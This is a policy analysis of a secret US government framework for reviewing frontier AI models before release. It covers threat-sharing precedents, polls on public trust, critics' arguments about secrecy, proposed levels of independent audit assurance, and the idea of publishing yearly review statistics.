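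The history of AIS only partly fits this theory. The largest loss of members came in 2021, before the number of warnings collapsed, so the collapse can't have caused it. Poor quality might have caused it, since auditors had found quality problems in the previous two years. Another third of the members left in 2023, after the collapse, and membership recovered slightly in 2024 when the warnings did. That fits the theory better. But CISA also shut down the old version of AIS in May 2023, and some members may not have bothered to switch to the new one.

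The theory applies best to banks, hospitals and other operators, because they join a scheme to receive warnings. It applies less well to AI developers. OpenAI promised early access more than a month before the Gold Eagle clearinghouse opened, so the clearinghouse's performance can't have prompted the promise. Anthropic also agreed to take part in Gold Eagle before it had any results to judge.

Better distribution could make free riding more attractive. If every patch reaches every company promptly, a company that contributes nothing is as well protected as one that contributes a lot. Restricting warnings to members gives companies a stronger reason to join, but leaves the small hospital exposed. The clearinghouse could reduce this conflict by sending patches and urgent warnings to everyone, while giving contributors extra help, such as engineers to fix their software or a say in what to scan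 next.

Developers might also care about distribution. A developer that delays a release by 30 days so that others can patch their systems will want to know whether they did. If officials can show that partners fixed hundreds of serious flaws in that time, the developer can justify the delay to its shareholders. Without such figures, the delay looks like a loss with no benefit, and the developer has less reason to accept one for its next model.

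Unclear rules may deter companies sooner than poor results do. Two weeks after the launch, the administration still hadn't published guidance on how companies could work with Gold Eagle, how it would keep their information confidential or how it would set priorities, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

The argument that weak distribution lowers participation by operators is sound and has some support from AIS, but there is very little evidence that it affects AI developers. The inspector general sought opinions from AIS members. Organisations that left AIS could help to settle the point about operators, because they know why they left.

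## Surveys and public statements on trust

The framework needs several groups to trust it, and each has to trust it for something different:

- **Developers** have to believe that the agencies will keep their secrets and treat rival companies alike.
- **Defenders**, such as hospitals and banks, have to believe that a warning is accurate and worth interrupting their work for.
- **The public and Congress** have to believe that the review is a serious test and not a formality.

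Pollsters have measured only the public's trust, and only in AI companies and the government in general. No one appears to have published a survey of developers' staff or security professionals about the framework. In July, CBS News reported that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had posted a statement asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. But the statement wasn't about the framework, and only people who agreed with it would have signed. A developer's decision to hand over a model isn't a good measure of trust either, since a company under pressure might do so without trusting anyone.

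### Polls on AI companies and the government

In May 2026, before Trump signed the order, CBS News (2026) and the polling firm YouGov asked Americans whether government policy "will, or will not, make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways". 6% thought it certainly would, 26% that it probably would, 47% that it probably would not and 20% that it certainly would not. Among Republicans, 52% expected government policy to ensure appropriate use, compared with 20% among Democrats.

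Other polls also found more doubt than confidence, though their questions differed. They include Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025). Demand Progress is an advocacy group that wants the framework published.

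| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress | November 24–25, 2025; 2,257 likely voters | Trust or distrust AI companies "to adequately prioritize safety" | 12% trust, 70% distrust |
| Fox News | January 23–26, 2026; 1,005 registered voters | Confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly | 36% have some or a great deal, 63% lack it |
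| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, 2026; US adults | Confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" | 67% have little or none |
| Pew Research Center | Same survey | Confidence in companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" | 59% have little or none |
| CBS News | May 13–15, 2026; 2,064 adults | Whether government policy will ensure appropriate use | 32% yes, 67% no |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 2026; 1,320 adults | Whether the government has done too little, too much or "about the right amount" to regulate AI | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |

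In April 2025 Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 73% of Americans thought businesses weren't transparent enough about their use of AI, and 69% thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate it. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,397 adults in March 2026, and about three-quarters gave similar answers, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026).

People who distrust AI companies may still accept a partnership between the companies and the government. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults, who tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves and wanted companies and the government to share the job. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, in which 54% assigned the tech industry a great deal of responsibility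 for regulating AI and 51% assigned the federal government the same. These answers are at least compatible with a framework in which officials test models that companies volunteer.

Pew's results suggest that polls on government oversight partly measure what people think of the president. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Opinions of companies moved in the same directions, but by only six or seven points. If a Democrat became president in 2029 and kept the framework unchanged, many Democrats would probably gain confidence in government oversight and many Republicans would lose it.

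Annenberg's survey is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of the order, because the same 1,241 people answered in February and March and again in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%, which could easily be chance. The surveys could detect a large change in opinion, since opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%. The order therefore didn't noticeably satisfy the demand for regulation, at least in its first few weeks. But many respondents may never have heard of it, and the agencies hadn't finished the framework.

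### A voluntary or a required review

The poll closest to the framework is *AI Toplines* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group. On June 10 and 11, AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between two approaches. Under voluntary review, companies "could choose to let the federal government test their most advanced models before release". Under required review, they would have to submit the models. Required review was preferred by 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats (70%), Republicans (62%) and independents (62%), while 22% preferred voluntary review.

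This shows that voters prefer compulsion, not that they distrust the voluntary scheme. In the same poll, 59% supported the government's existing work with AI companies to test models before release. Since 59% and 65% add up to 124%, at least 24% of voters must have both supported that testing and preferred to make it compulsory. AIPI didn't ask whether people would prefer a voluntary review to none, which is the choice they face until Congress passes a law.

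AIPI's other questions show why the wording matters. In one, AIPI told voters that the White House was "considering" an executive order on safety reviews, although Trump had signed one the week before. In another, it asked them to agree or disagree with the statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. 84% of voters agreed, but people tend to agree with statements, and this one combined a claim about the risk with a demand for action.

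None of these polls measures whether people trust the framework. Someone might doubt that AI will be used in "appropriate ways" because of job losses or fake videos, and still think the NSA is good at testing hacking ability. CBS News (2026) noted that people who doubted government policy were especially likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pollsters also can't describe the framework accurately to respondents, because its text is unpublished.

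The later polls have the same limitation. In the autumn, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press story about the AP's own poll. In October, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These results show that the public worries about the danger the framework addresses, but not whether people think 30 days of government testing would reduce it.

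### What critics and supporters say

Critics on both the left and the right have objected to the framework's secrecy. Their statements show what they think trust requires, but don't measure anyone else's trust.

The most developed argument comes from Londoño (2026), who wrote *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He says the purpose of evaluating a model is to give people a second opinion on the developer's claims. If something later goes wrong, a business that used the model can use that opinion to judge whether it made a mistake or the developer missed a flaw. He argues that a secret evaluation can't help with this, and that it invites suspicion whatever officials decide, because people may see an approval as a favour or a rejection as a punishment.

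He accepts that officials should hide details that could help an attacker, but he sees no reason to hide the evaluation criteria or the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art". He also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim could still be liable for the damage if the government had approved its model.

Londoño concludes that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. That goes too far, because a secret review could still find a serious flaw and give a hospital's software supplier time to fix its product, even if nobody outside trusts the review. Publication would also leave some of his questions unanswered. He wants to know that models have no major misalignment (a tendency to pursue goals their developers didn't intend), but the order's benchmark measures only hacking ability.

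In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Rocco reports that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared the framework with bank regulation. Carson said that a rulebook can control companies only if outsiders know the rules, and that a bank's outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. The comparison supports publishing the rules more than publishing the test, since the Federal Reserve kept many details of its stress-test models secret for years.

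On September 9 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led 28 organisations in a letter asking Trump to release the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, partly so that Congress can use them when it writes a law. The signatories accept that officials may need to withhold some parts. They warn that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and allow regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy also sued in September to get the framework and the legal reasoning behind it.

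The letter has an impressive range of signatories, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity. But the Center for American Progress, the R Street Institute and Demand Progress all signed it, so their separate criticisms shouldn't count as independent support. Organisations that campaign for open government would also probably object to the secrecy even if most people didn't mind it.

Officials showed the framework to a selected group, and most smaller and open-source companies were not in it, according to Gold. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) and the Washington Examiner's *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* both present this as an unfair advantage for large companies. It is not known whether it has hurt any small developer. Open-weight models are reportedly exempt, and if so, their developers lose little from not seeing the framework.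 A small developer of closed models has the strongest case for complaint if it expects its next model to be covered and has never seen the rules.

Defenders could make a similar complaint about how trusted partners are chosen. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative never published clear membership criteria, and its first members were mostly large technology and security firms such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. CISA's advisory committee told the agency to explain how companies could join, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

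By contrast, Altman called OpenAI's Astra review "productive." Unlike the critics, he has been through the process, but he also has good reason to be polite about agencies that can complicate his next launch. He wouldn't know whether officials treated OpenAI's rivals the same way, so his comment isn't evidence on that question.

The Semafor columnist suspects there isn't much to hide yet, and compares AI with 1920s aeroplanes, which took decades of accidents and regulation to become safe. That makes a cover-up seem less likely, but it gives little reason to trust the review. The columnist also concedes that keeping the whole process secret doesn't inspire confidence, and that governments don't approve medicines or test cars this way.

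The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The main critics would let officials keep the sensitive details secret, and neither Altman nor the columnist has explained why the definitions need to be secret.

### What an independent auditor could vouch for

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors examine AI companies' confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can use without seeing the evidence. They argue that publishing more information isn't enough, because many details should stay confidential and it takes an expert to interpret them. Some of the researchers work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain business from the proposal.

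They define four AI assurance levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could claim | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Several versions of one system for a few weeks or months, with some safeguards switched off, and a few internal documents | "In three weeks we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks" | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides |
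| **AAL-2** | Partial access to the workings of important systems for months, plus test logs, records of decisions and staff interviews | "We repeated the company's tests, and it followed its own release procedure" | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| **AAL-3** | Every model, process and decision, over several years | "The company has done no large training run in secret" | Tampered monitoring tools; collusion; compromised hardware |
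| **AAL-4** | Continuous, tamper-evident records, checks of the hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams | "The company has kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Entirely new ways of cheating |

(The claims are simplified versions of the paper's examples.)

The levels discourage people from reading too much into a good result. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can be right for one system but wrong for the company as a whole. An auditor might find a company's public chatbot well controlled, for example, even though an internal version with wider permissions is not. The audited system's settings can also change a week later. They therefore want every finding to include its assumptions and to expire when those no longer hold.

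By this measure, the US framework can't offer much assurance. An AAL-2 audit takes months, but the order allows at most 30 days. The NSA may have better testers than a private auditor and can use secret intelligence about how attackers work, but it would examine the model, not the company that built it. If a developer advertised that its model had "passed government review", customers might assume a level of assurance like AAL-3 when the evidence was closer to AAL-1.

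In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate very roughly that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1m or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Auditing six developers once at AAL-2 might therefore cost about $6m, which is little for such companies.

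Each company that signed the White House Accord can decide what its outside auditor examines, so a three-week test and a three-year investigation might both count as audits. If each company had to publish the assurance level of its audit, outsiders could at least tell the two apart.

Developers might worry that auditors could also leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises, or use secure computing environments that let them test a model without copying it. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software of this kind, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The public worries that a company will choose a lenient auditor and pay for a good report. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and, from AAL-3 up, payment by someone other than the company.

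The larger problem is that this proposal is for auditing developers, while most complaints about the framework concern the government. An excellent audit of OpenAI wouldn't show whether the NSA treats OpenAI and a smaller rival alike. To check that, someone with the security clearances to see the benchmark, such as an inspector general or the GAO, has to examine the agencies.

### Could yearly totals build trust?

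Publishing yearly figures on the reviews, as De Mooy proposes, would be cheaper than an audit. Suppose the government reported that it had reviewed nine models from five developers in a year and designated four as covered. Suppose it also reported that the median review took 12 days and the longest took 29, and that developers fixed serious flaws in three models before release. Outsiders would learn that the reviews happen, that agencies respect the time limit and that reviews sometimes lead developers to fix a model. If 15 frontier models had come out that year, Congress could also ask about the six that weren't reviewed.

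None of this would reveal the test's tasks. But in such a small industry, totals can give away more than they seem to:

- If the government designated all nine models, the total reveals the result for each one.
- If only two developers submitted a model each and the government designated one of the models, each developer can work out the other's result from its own.
- If public hacking tests rank models in about the same order as the secret benchmark, the number of designated models roughly locates the threshold. With four designated out of nine, it lies between the fourth and fifth on the public list.

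Officials could reduce these risks by waiting a year before publishing, or by giving ranges such as "five to ten models". They could also publish the number and length of the reviews but not the number of designations. That would hide the results for individual models, but readers could not tell a review process that never designates anything from one that designates everything.

The figures also need checking, since an agency that reports on its own programme has a reason to choose flattering ones. Even accurate totals can't show that the testing is good. If testers find no serious flaws in nine models, either the models are safe or the testers are poor. To find out which, the GAO could give the testers a model with ten planted flaws, publish how many they found, and give Congress the details in private.

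It is unclear whether such figures would make people trust the framework more, but a pollster could test this cheaply. The pollster would describe the framework to 1,500 people and divide them at random into three groups of 500. One group would get no further information, another would read the yearly totals, and the third would read only a sentence saying the government had reviewed the most advanced models. A gap of more than about six percentage points between two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the vague sentence raised trust as much as the totals did, people would be responding to reassurance rather than evidence, so a rise in trust would be a poor reason to think the reviews were good.
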